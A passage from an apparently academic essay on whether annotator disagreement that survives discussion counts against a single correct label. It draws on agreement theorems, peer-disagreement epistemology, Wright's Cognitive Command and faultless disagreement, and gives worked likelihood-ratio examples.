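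This argument requires Ana to consider what she would have believed before she had any prior, and it is unclear that she would have believed anything. Hellman (2007), in *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors*, sets out a similar objection to the usual story behind common priors. There was never a moment when everyone had the same information, because from birth people take in different experiences and filter them differently. Hellman also proved that, for two people with different priors, a certain measure of the distance between those priors sets the largest disagreement that can persist as common knowledge.

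Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, showed that agreement doesn't require a full common prior. It is enough that people assign the same probabilities whenever they have the same information, and that each person's own reasoning meets some conditions. Annotator training arguably aims for something like this. But Ana, at 86%, and Ben, at 27%, don't meet even this weaker requirement if the two cues are all the information they have.

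### The same beliefs with different labels

Annotators with identical beliefs can still choose different labels. Suppose Ana and Ben start from even odds again, share their cues, and both conclude that a review is 60% likely to be sarcastic. Ana calls a review sarcastic whenever she thinks that more likely than not. Ben does so only above 70%, because he thinks it is worse to accuse a sincere customer of sarcasm than to miss a joke. His threshold makes sense if he considers the false accusation about 2.3 times as bad (0.7/0.3). Ana therefore labels the review sarcastic and Ben labels it sincere.

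Each had chosen the same label before they talked, when their beliefs were at 75% and 33%. A study that recorded only labels would count this as a dispute that discussion had failed to settle, although discussion had removed the entire difference between their beliefs. If their thresholds were reversed, Ana would start with "sarcastic" and Ben with "sincere", and they would swap labels after talking.

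If annotators have a common prior and the same threshold, they can't have common knowledge that their labels differ. This follows from Cave and Bacharach's extension of Aumann's theorem from beliefs to actions. Bonanno and Nehring illustrate the extension with two detectives from the same police school, who tell each other whom they plan to arrest but not what clues they have. If their plans become common knowledge, they will arrest the same person. The result requires them to follow the same rule, and the rule must satisfy the "sure-thing principle", which says that if they would make the same arrest whatever a further test showed, they should make it without the test. A fixed threshold satisfies this principle.

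### What a surviving dispute can mean

If Ana and Ben still disagree after talking, at least one assumption behind agreement has failed. The table shows six ways this could happen with the same two cues. Ana and Ben both start at even odds and use a threshold of 50% unless the table shows otherwise.

| What failed | Example | Ana | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sharing of evidence | Ana never mentions her cue | 60% | 33% |
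| Updating | Ben counts his own cue twice | 60% | 43% |
| Trust | Each thinks there is an even chance that the other's cue is worthless | 68% | 45% |
| Common prior | Ana starts at 4 to 1 for, Ben at 4 to 1 against | 86% | 27% |
| Common threshold | Ben requires more than 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Common question | Ana judges what the writer meant, Ben how most readers would take it | 60% | 30%, for a different claim |

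(For the row on trust, Ana's cue appears in 75% of sarcastic reviews and 25% of sincere ones, Ben's in a third and two-thirds, and a worthless cue is no better than a coin toss.)

Ana labels the review "sarcastic" and Ben labels it "sincere" in every row, so the labels alone can't show which assumption failed. When one of these assumptions fails, there may still be a fact about whether the review is sarcastic. The writer may have meant it as a joke even if Ana and Ben have different priors or don't trust each other. If they are answering different questions, each question may have its own correct answer. But the theory doesn't support the single-label view either, because it assumes that the review is or isn't sarcastic.

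Researchers could often narrow down the cause by asking annotators a few more questions. If annotators gave a probability with each label, a difference in thresholds would be easy to spot. Asking them beforehand how common sarcasm is in such reviews would roughly measure their priors. After the discussion, each annotator could list the other's reasons and rate their strength. Leaving out a reason would suggest unshared evidence, while listing it but rating it weak would suggest distrust or a different interpretation. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's sliders recorded something close to a probability, but most of the studies described earlier collected only labels or scores.

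## Whether surviving disagreement counts against a single correct label

Disagreement is better evidence that there is nothing to be right about when it survives a careful discussion, because the discussion gave people a chance to bring out mistakes and missing information. People have long taken disagreement alone as a sign of this. In a passage discussed at the start of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus concludes that nothing is good or bad by nature, because one person thinks a thing good and another thinks it bad. That argument is poor as it stands, since one of the two may be wrong.

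Suppose Ana and Ben discuss the comment "you absolute muppet" for an hour. Ana still calls it toxic and Ben still calls it acceptable, though each can repeat the other's reasons. The single-label view holds that one of them is wrong, while the plural-label view allows that the comment may have no single correct label. Ana and Ben may also have been answering different questions, each correctly.

### The case for one correct label

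Disagreement can persist even when a question has a known answer. Every question in *MicroTalk* had an official answer, yet workers often didn't change their minds when shown the opposing argument.

In *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, Enoch (2008) defends moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Enoch argues that there can be a moral truth even if good arguments would never convince everyone who misses it, contrary to what an opponent of realism might claim. Some people may not be clever enough to follow the argument, may have strange ideas about what counts as evidence, may refuse to listen, or may have something to lose. Enoch suspects that such points apply well beyond morality, and they seem to apply to labels, since a review can be sarcastic even if no argument would ever convince Ben that it is.

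Enoch also argues that a dispute can itself be evidence of a mistake. In his example, Joan and John are both intelligent and careful, and neither seems tired. They work separately through the same long calculation and get different results. Since the calculation has only one correct result, at least one of them must have made a mistake, even if nobody can find it.

But this works only because people already believe that arithmetic has one right answer, and Enoch accepts that the argument depends on such a belief. An observer who starts with no view about a subject, and finds it implausible that either side has made a mistake, has some reason to doubt that there is a single answer. Researchers with a disputed toxicity label are often in that position. The relation sentences came with an official definition, much as a calculation comes with the rules of arithmetic, but without a detailed guideline,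 researchers have no comparable reason to assume that "you absolute muppet" must be either toxic or not.

Defenders of the single-label view can also point out that real raters never share everything they know, so a dispute may survive only because something went unsaid. In *Reasonable Religious Disagreements*, Feldman asks what "epistemic peers" should believe once they have shared their evidence. Peers are roughly equal in intelligence, reasoning ability and background information, and they have shared their evidence when they have discussed the topic fully and held back nothing relevant. In one example, Early and Late both hear a six o'clock forecast of rain. Early goes to bed, while Late stays up and hears a revised forecast of no rain. The next morning they disagree, and both are reasonable. Once Late mentions the second forecast, it is hard to see how they could reasonably go on disagreeing.

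Feldman concludes that peers who have shared their evidence can't reasonably disagree, according to the summary in *The Possibility of Reasonable Disagreement*. *Religious Disagreements and Epistemic Rationality* (2013) adds that, on Feldman's view, they should suspend judgment. For annotators, this would mean choosing "irresolvable" or "not sure" if the form allows it.

The item could still have a correct label. Feldman assumes that in any genuine disagreement at least one side is wrong, even if nobody can tell which. The conclusion is about how confident raters should be, so someone who believes each item has a single correct label can accept it. But if the conclusion is right, recording only "toxic" for the muppet comment would imply more confidence than either Ana or Ben was entitled to.

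*Religious Disagreements and Epistemic Rationality* also objects that complete sharing is unrealistic, because people's starting points affect what they count as evidence and how they weigh it. Ben may have spent years among friends who call each other muppets. He can tell Ana this, but he can't give her the experience that makes the word sound affectionate to him. So a dispute could plausibly survive even though it has a correct answer. This is also a problem for the single-label view, because if nobody can ever share everything, its defenders can blame any surviving dispute on something left unshared.

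### When nobody can find the mistake

The plural-label view is most convincing when competent raters still disagree after exchanging reasons and checking for mistakes and missing context. Saying that one of them is wrong explains the disagreement only if the researcher can also identify the error. Otherwise, the claim gives her no way to predict which rater will change their mind or what would end the dispute.

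Philosophers have had a similar argument about morality. Realists usually explain moral disagreement by saying that something has gone wrong on one side. Enoch mentions poor reasoning, manipulation and a failure to imagine other people's situations, but he emphasizes self-interest. Peter Singer and Peter Unger believe that people should give away nearly all their money to relieve famine. If they are right, almost everyone else is wrong, and self-interest explains why, since people who accepted the conclusion would have to give up most of what they own or think very badly of themselves. Self-interest also predicts which side people will take. Enoch remarks that it would have been surprising if the American South had thought slavery wrong and the North had not.

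Philosophers call an explanation of moral disagreement "defusing" if it removes the threat that the disagreement poses to realism, for example by attributing it to ignorance, partiality or irrationality. In 2008, John Doris and Alexandra Plakias argued tentatively, on empirical grounds, that some moral disagreement remains between people who are not ignorant, partial or irrational. Fitzpatrick disputes this in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, drawing on hypotheses about how people acquire moral norms and make moral judgments. But Smyth (2021) argues that one popular defusing explanation, ignorance of non-moral facts, will almost always fail for the disagreements that should worry realists. Enoch also doubts that factual ignorance fully explains moral disagreement, since a Nazi who learned more about the physiology of pain would probably still be a Nazi.

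Annotation researchers have an advantage over philosophers here because they can often remove the supposed cause of a dispute, for instance by supplying missing context, and see whether the dispute ends. They can also test for partiality. Suppose the comment insults a politician whom Ben dislikes. Researchers could show similar raters the same insult aimed at a politician from the other party and check whether their labels depend on whom they support.

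Few studies have tested several such explanations on the same items. Weber-Genzel and colleagues' annotators stood by most of their labels when they reviewed them, which makes careless error a less likely explanation, but other ways of explaining the disagreement away may still apply. The sleep technologists who met in person sometimes resolved a dispute just by changing their display settings. If they hadn't found that the settings mattered, a researcher might easily have mistaken the dispute for a principled difference between experts.

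### Cognitive Command

In *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), the philosopher Crispin Wright gave a more exact form to the idea that disputes about objective matters must involve a mistake, using a condition called Cognitive Command. *Realism, Pure and Simple?* (Wright, 1994) restates it. A subject meets the condition if people can know a priori, without investigating particular disputes, that every disagreement about it involves some cognitive shortcoming, unless the disagreement is due to vagueness. Typical shortcomings are bad reasoning and missing evidence.

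Wright (1996), in *Response to Commentators*, distinguishes three kinds of vagueness that can excuse a dispute:

| What is vague | Example from annotation |
| --- | --- |
| The claim | "Toxic" has no sharp boundary |
| The conditions for accepting the claim | The guideline doesn't settle what evidence justifies the label "sarcastic" |
| How much evidence each person requires | Ana calls a review sarcastic above 50% confidence, Ben only above 70% |

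A dispute that survives for one of these reasons doesn't show that the subject lacks objectivity. The last exception matters most, because people who agree on the evidence often weigh it differently. The philosopher Terence Horgan raised this problem with the example of scientists who agree on which evidence is relevant but not on what it supports overall. Wright answers that the exception for personal thresholds already covers such cases. That may be so, but the exception also makes the condition much harder to apply. In the umbrella review, one annotator gives more weight to the five stars and another to the four minutes. If their dispute counts as vagueness, so will many others, and few surviving disputes will be left to test whether sarcasm is objective.

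Another philosopher, Timothy Williamson, objected that every subject meets the condition trivially. If one person believes that rhubarb is delicious and another believes that it is disgusting, they can't both be right. So at least one of them has a belief that isn't true, which looks like a cognitive shortcoming even in a matter of taste.

Wright compares the rhubarb dispute to one about a shade on the border between red and purple. One person may call it red and another purple, and neither has to give up their answer. It would be wrong to infer that one of them has made an error, but Wright doesn't conclude that neither has, because anyone who calls the shade purple must think that a person who denies it is mistaken. We can say only that nothing compels us to find a mistake. This position requires giving up the classical rule that "it is not the case that nobody is wrong" implies "somebody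 is wrong".

Wright's other reply is more useful for annotation. On some subjects, such as the taste of rhubarb, it makes little sense to suppose that the truth could be hidden from everyone. If a person is wrong about such a subject, she must have reached her opinion in a flawed way. Anyone who knew about the flaw would have reason to distrust her opinion, even with no opinion of their own.

Researchers could look for such flaws by giving referees a record of how each rater worked, including how long she spent, which earlier messages she opened and which rules she cited, while hiding the comment and the labels. The referees would mark any sign of unreliable work. If they found no more flaws in surviving disputes than in comparable items on which raters had agreed, the claim that raters' shortcomings cause these disputes would have little independent support.

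This requirement doesn't apply where the truth may be impossible to detect. Wright describes two scientists who both follow good scientific method and reach conflicting theories. If there is a fact about which theory is true, at least one scientist has a false belief, and Wright counts that alone as a shortcoming. Sarcasm is arguably similar, because the shopper may have meant the umbrella review as a joke even if nothing in the text shows it, so a reader could be wrong despite reading carefully. Toxicity is different if it depends on how reasonable people would react to a comment, because it would be odd for a comment to be toxic if no informed reader could tell. Failing to find anyone's mistake is therefore better evidence against a single correct label for toxicity than for sarcasm.

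Raters may also know things they can't give reasons for. Wright discusses the philosopher Mark Sainsbury's example of people who can sort male chicks from female ones but may have little idea how they do it. They would do badly in a study that asked them to persuade each other. Wright accepts that they are detecting a real difference, because other methods can confirm the sex of a chick. An experienced annotator who recognises a threat in unfamiliar slang may have a similar skill. But without some outside check, nobody can tell whether she is using such a skill or following a habit she can't justify.

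### Disagreement without fault

When two people disagree about whether rhubarb tastes good, many people would say that neither is wrong. Wright (2006), in *Intuitionism, Realism, Relativism and Rhubarb*, calls this the Ordinary View of such disputes. On this view, the two people's attitudes really are incompatible, but neither person need be at fault, and both can rationally keep their views even when they see that they will never agree. Some defenders of plural labels would describe Ana and Ben's disagreement the same way.

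In *Faultless Disagreement*, Kölbel defines a faultless disagreement as one in which A believes a proposition, B believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. He sets out a simple proof that no such disagreement is possible. If the muppet comment is toxic, Ben believes something untrue, and if it isn't, Ana does. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so in either case one of them has made a mistake.

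One way to soften this conclusion is to hold that only one label is correct, but that an annotator can choose the wrong one without having reasoned badly. Davis (2015), in *Faultless disagreement, cognitive command, and epistemic peers*, discusses a view on which fully informed people with the same standards can disagree without either reasoning badly, though only one is right. Hu (2020), in *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement*, defends a related account.

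Kölbel finds such views puzzling because they allow a flawless method to lead people to a false belief. When the evidence is that misleading or thin, a careful thinker should withhold judgment. This is a reasonable objection about beliefs, but annotators often aren't free to withhold judgment. If the form offers only "toxic" and "acceptable", an annotator who is 55% sure of one label must still choose. Even if her confidence is perfectly calibrated, she will be wrong in 45% of such cases.

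Kölbel's own solution is to make truth relative to a perspective. Believing something untrue from one's own perspective is then a mistake, but two people with different perspectives can contradict each other without either being mistaken. This isn't possible for every subject. If one person correctly believes that a room has 25 chairs, nobody else can correctly deny it. But a teacher who dislikes chocolate ice cream will usually still let a child call it delicious. If judging toxicity is more like judging taste than counting chairs, a dataset could treat both Ana's and Ben's labels as correct, as long as it recorded who gave each one.

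Even then, raters could make mistakes. In one of Kölbel's examples, a man thinks one film star is prettier than another only because he has forgotten what the second looked like, and looking at a photograph could correct him. Likewise, an annotator who skipped half a comment can be wrong about its toxicity by her own standards. Researchers who accept the plural-label view therefore don't have to keep every label.

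Kölbel also accepts the philosopher Huw Price's argument that presuming error is useful in practice. People who assume that one of them must be wrong have a reason to argue, and in arguing they exchange information and catch slips. Annotators who assumed from the start that every dispute was faultless would have little reason to check whether one of them had misread the comment. Even a team that holds the plural-label view should therefore probably begin by looking for an error.

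Wright (2021), in *Alethic pluralism, deflationism, and faultless disagreement*, reports that most theorists have come to reject faultless disagreement as incoherent. Wright now questions the two main attempts to defend it, relativism like Kölbel's and Wright's own earlier appeal to non-classical logic.

However, the plural-label view doesn't depend on it, because an item could have no single correct label just by being a borderline case. But Enoch points out that calling a matter indeterminate doesn't make both sides right. If it is indeterminate whether the comment is toxic, Ana is wrong to think it definitely is, and Ben is wrong to think it definitely isn't. The best label would be "borderline", which neither of them chose.

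### Answers to different questions

Perhaps Ana means that strangers would find the comment insulting, and Ben means that its writer was being affectionate. If so, both may be right. Feldman gives the example of two people who argue over whether John went to the bank, when one means a financial institution and the other means a riverside.

This is often the right explanation. Jiang and colleagues found that annotators had judged different parts of the same sentence in more than a fifth of their pairs. The psychiatrists whom Jafari and colleagues interviewed looked for different things in a chatbot's response, so they may have been answering different questions even when they gave the same score. It also explains why a long discussion can achieve nothing, since Ana's evidence about strangers gives Ben no reason to change his mind about the writer.

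Researchers risk explaining away any dispute this way, since they could always decide afterwards that the raters must have meant different things. Kölbel criticises a general version of the idea, on which "Matisse is better than Picasso" means only "I prefer Matisse to Picasso". Suppose someone believes on Monday that Matisse is better and that she prefers him. She studies some paintings on Tuesday and no longer thinks that Matisse is better. She will then say that she was wrong on Monday about who was better, but right about which painter she preferred at the time. She couldn't say this if the two beliefs were the same.

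An annotator who withdraws her label after rereading and rejecting her old reason presumably means that the label was wrong, not that it accurately reported how she felt a month ago. So at least some labels are more than reports of a personal reaction.

Ana and Ben's disagreement doesn't show that they mean the same thing by "toxic", because people who use a word differently may be arguing about how to use it. Plunkett and Sundell (2013) call this "metalinguistic negotiation" in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, which examines the inference from disagreement to shared meaning. Ana and Ben might each apply their own standard correctly and still disagree about which standard a moderation team should adopt. More information about the comment wouldn't settle that. A new rule in the guideline would settle what annotators should do, though Ana or Ben might think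 it a bad rule.

Researchers can check whether raters have answered different questions by writing out both questions and asking both raters to answer each one. If Ana and Ben agree that the writer meant no harm and that most strangers would take offence, they disagreed only about which question to answer. If they still disagree about what the writer meant, their disagreement is real, and that question may have a correct answer.

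### How much survival should change a researcher's mind

A surviving dispute is evidence against a single correct label only to the extent that disputes without a correct label survive more often than disputes with one. The strength of this evidence is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = (survival rate without a single correct label) / (survival rate with one)

Suppose that 60% of disputes over items without a single correct label survive discussion, compared with 30% of disputes over items with one. These figures are invented for illustration, as are those in the calculations below unless they come from a named study. A dispute is then twice as likely to survive if the item has no single correct label. A researcher who began at even odds and saw a dispute survive should move to odds of 2 to 1, or a 67% probability, that the item has no single correct label.

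That is a fairly small shift, and the result depends heavily on where she starts. If she initially thinks 80% of disputed items have a correct label, the odds that an item has none rise from 1:4 to 1:2, a probability of 33%. After seeing the dispute survive, she should still think the item probably has a correct label. This is similar to Enoch's point about arithmetic, where people are so sure there is a single answer that Joan and John's dispute hardly affects their confidence.

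The ratio also falls as discussions get worse. Suppose that in some discussions nobody really listens, and 90% of disputes survive whether or not they have a correct label. The other discussions work as before, with survival rates of 30% and 60%.

| Discussions in which people listen | Survival with a correct label | Survival without one | Likelihood ratio | Even odds become |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
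| All | 30% | 60% | 2 | 67% |
| Half | 60% | 75% | 1.25 | 56% |
| A quarter | 75% | 82.5% | 1.1 | 52% |
| None | 90% | 90% | 1 | 50% |

If annotators don't listen to each other, a disagreement that survives discussion is no evidence about the item. A high survival rate can therefore look like strong support for the view that items can have more than one correct label, when it mostly reflects poor discussion.

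Researchers need items with ground truth to measure how often disputes with a correct label survive. Existing studies suggest that the rate varies widely. In the word puzzles in *Cicero*, discussion reduced the number of wrong labels from 28 to one. In *MicroTalk*, workers kept their answers more than half the time after reading a careful argument against them. Neither figure is a survival rate, but suppose the rates were 5% for the puzzles and 55% for *MicroTalk*'s relation questions. If 60% of disputes without a correct label survived in both cases, the likelihood ratios would be 12 and about 1.1. Starting from even odds, a dispute's survival would then raise the probability that it has no single correct label to 92% for the puzzles, but only to 52% for the relation questions.

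A researcher who studies toxic comments can't safely apply either figure to her own data. She needs items with ground truth that are about as hard as hers, discussed by similar raters under the same rules. Such items are hard to find because the records or rules that supply ground truth often also make disputes easier to settle. If she relies on easy items, she will underestimate how often disputes survive when there is a correct label, and so overestimate how strongly survival counts against one. For sarcasm, she could collect reviews from people who state privately whether they were joking, and have raters discuss the reviews without seeing those statements.

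It is even harder to find out how often disputes survive when an item has no correct label, because no authority can certify that it lacks one. Researchers could write deliberately ambiguous items, such as asking who had the telescope in "she saw the man with the telescope", but raters may notice the ambiguity at once and agree that the question has no answer. They might not do this with a borderline insult.

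Repeating the discussion with new panels may add little evidence, because some items with a correct label are hard for almost everyone. If three panels fail to settle a dispute and each failure is independent evidence with a ratio of 2, the combined ratio is 8, and even odds that no single label is correct become a probability of 89%. In the extreme case, though, every panel would fail to settle the same 30% of disputes with a correct label and the same 60% of disputes without one, and the ratio would stay at 2 however many panels tried.

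These calculations also clarify the charge that the single-label view is untestable. If a defender of the view blames every surviving dispute on a hidden shortcoming and counts every settled one as confirmation, without predicting a survival rate such as 30%, no rate could count against the view. She could make it testable by predicting how often disputes that have a correct label will survive a particular procedure, and which shortcomings will be found in the surviving disputes. If far more disputes survive than predicted and nobody finds those shortcomings, she should become less confident in the view.

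### What agreement shows

If disagreement that survives discussion is evidence against a single correct label, then agreement reached through discussion must be evidence for one. With the original figures, discussion settles 70% of disputes over items that have a correct label and 40% of disputes over items that don't. Agreement is therefore 1.75 times as likely when the item has a correct label, so starting from even odds, a settled dispute raises the probability that it has one to 64%.

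But discussions can also produce agreement too easily. Suppose in half of them someone gives way to end the session, so only 10% of disputes survive, whether or not they have a correct label. The table compares this with the earlier case, in which half the discussions failed because nobody listened.

| What goes wrong in half the discussions | Probability of no single correct label if the dispute survives | Probability of a correct label if it ends |
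| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67% | 64% |
| Nobody listens | 56% | 62% |
| Somebody gives way | 64% | 55% |

Agreement is more informative than disagreement when raters are stubborn, and less informative when they give way easily. Defenders of the plural-label view therefore can't dismiss every agreement as social pressure without evidence that raters were giving way. Otherwise their view would be as hard to test as the single-label view when its defenders blame every surviving dispute on a hidden shortcoming.

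Even sincere agreement may have a cause other than the truth. Enoch considers the argument that objective truths best explain widespread agreement on a subject, and notes the philosopher Sharon Street's alternative, that evolution more readily explains much of people's agreement about basic values. Annotators may agree because they learned the same convention, such as always counting mild insults as acceptable. They may also agree only in words. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, a paper about chatbots that agree too readily with their users, point out that two parties can both talk about "fairness" while applying different criteria.

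A shared bias is harder to detect. If none of the annotators knows a dialect, they may all mistake a friendly greeting in it for an insult. They would then agree without discussion, and the greeting would not appear among the disputed items. More panels of annotators who do not know the dialect would probably make the same mistake, but an annotator who spoke it could point it out.
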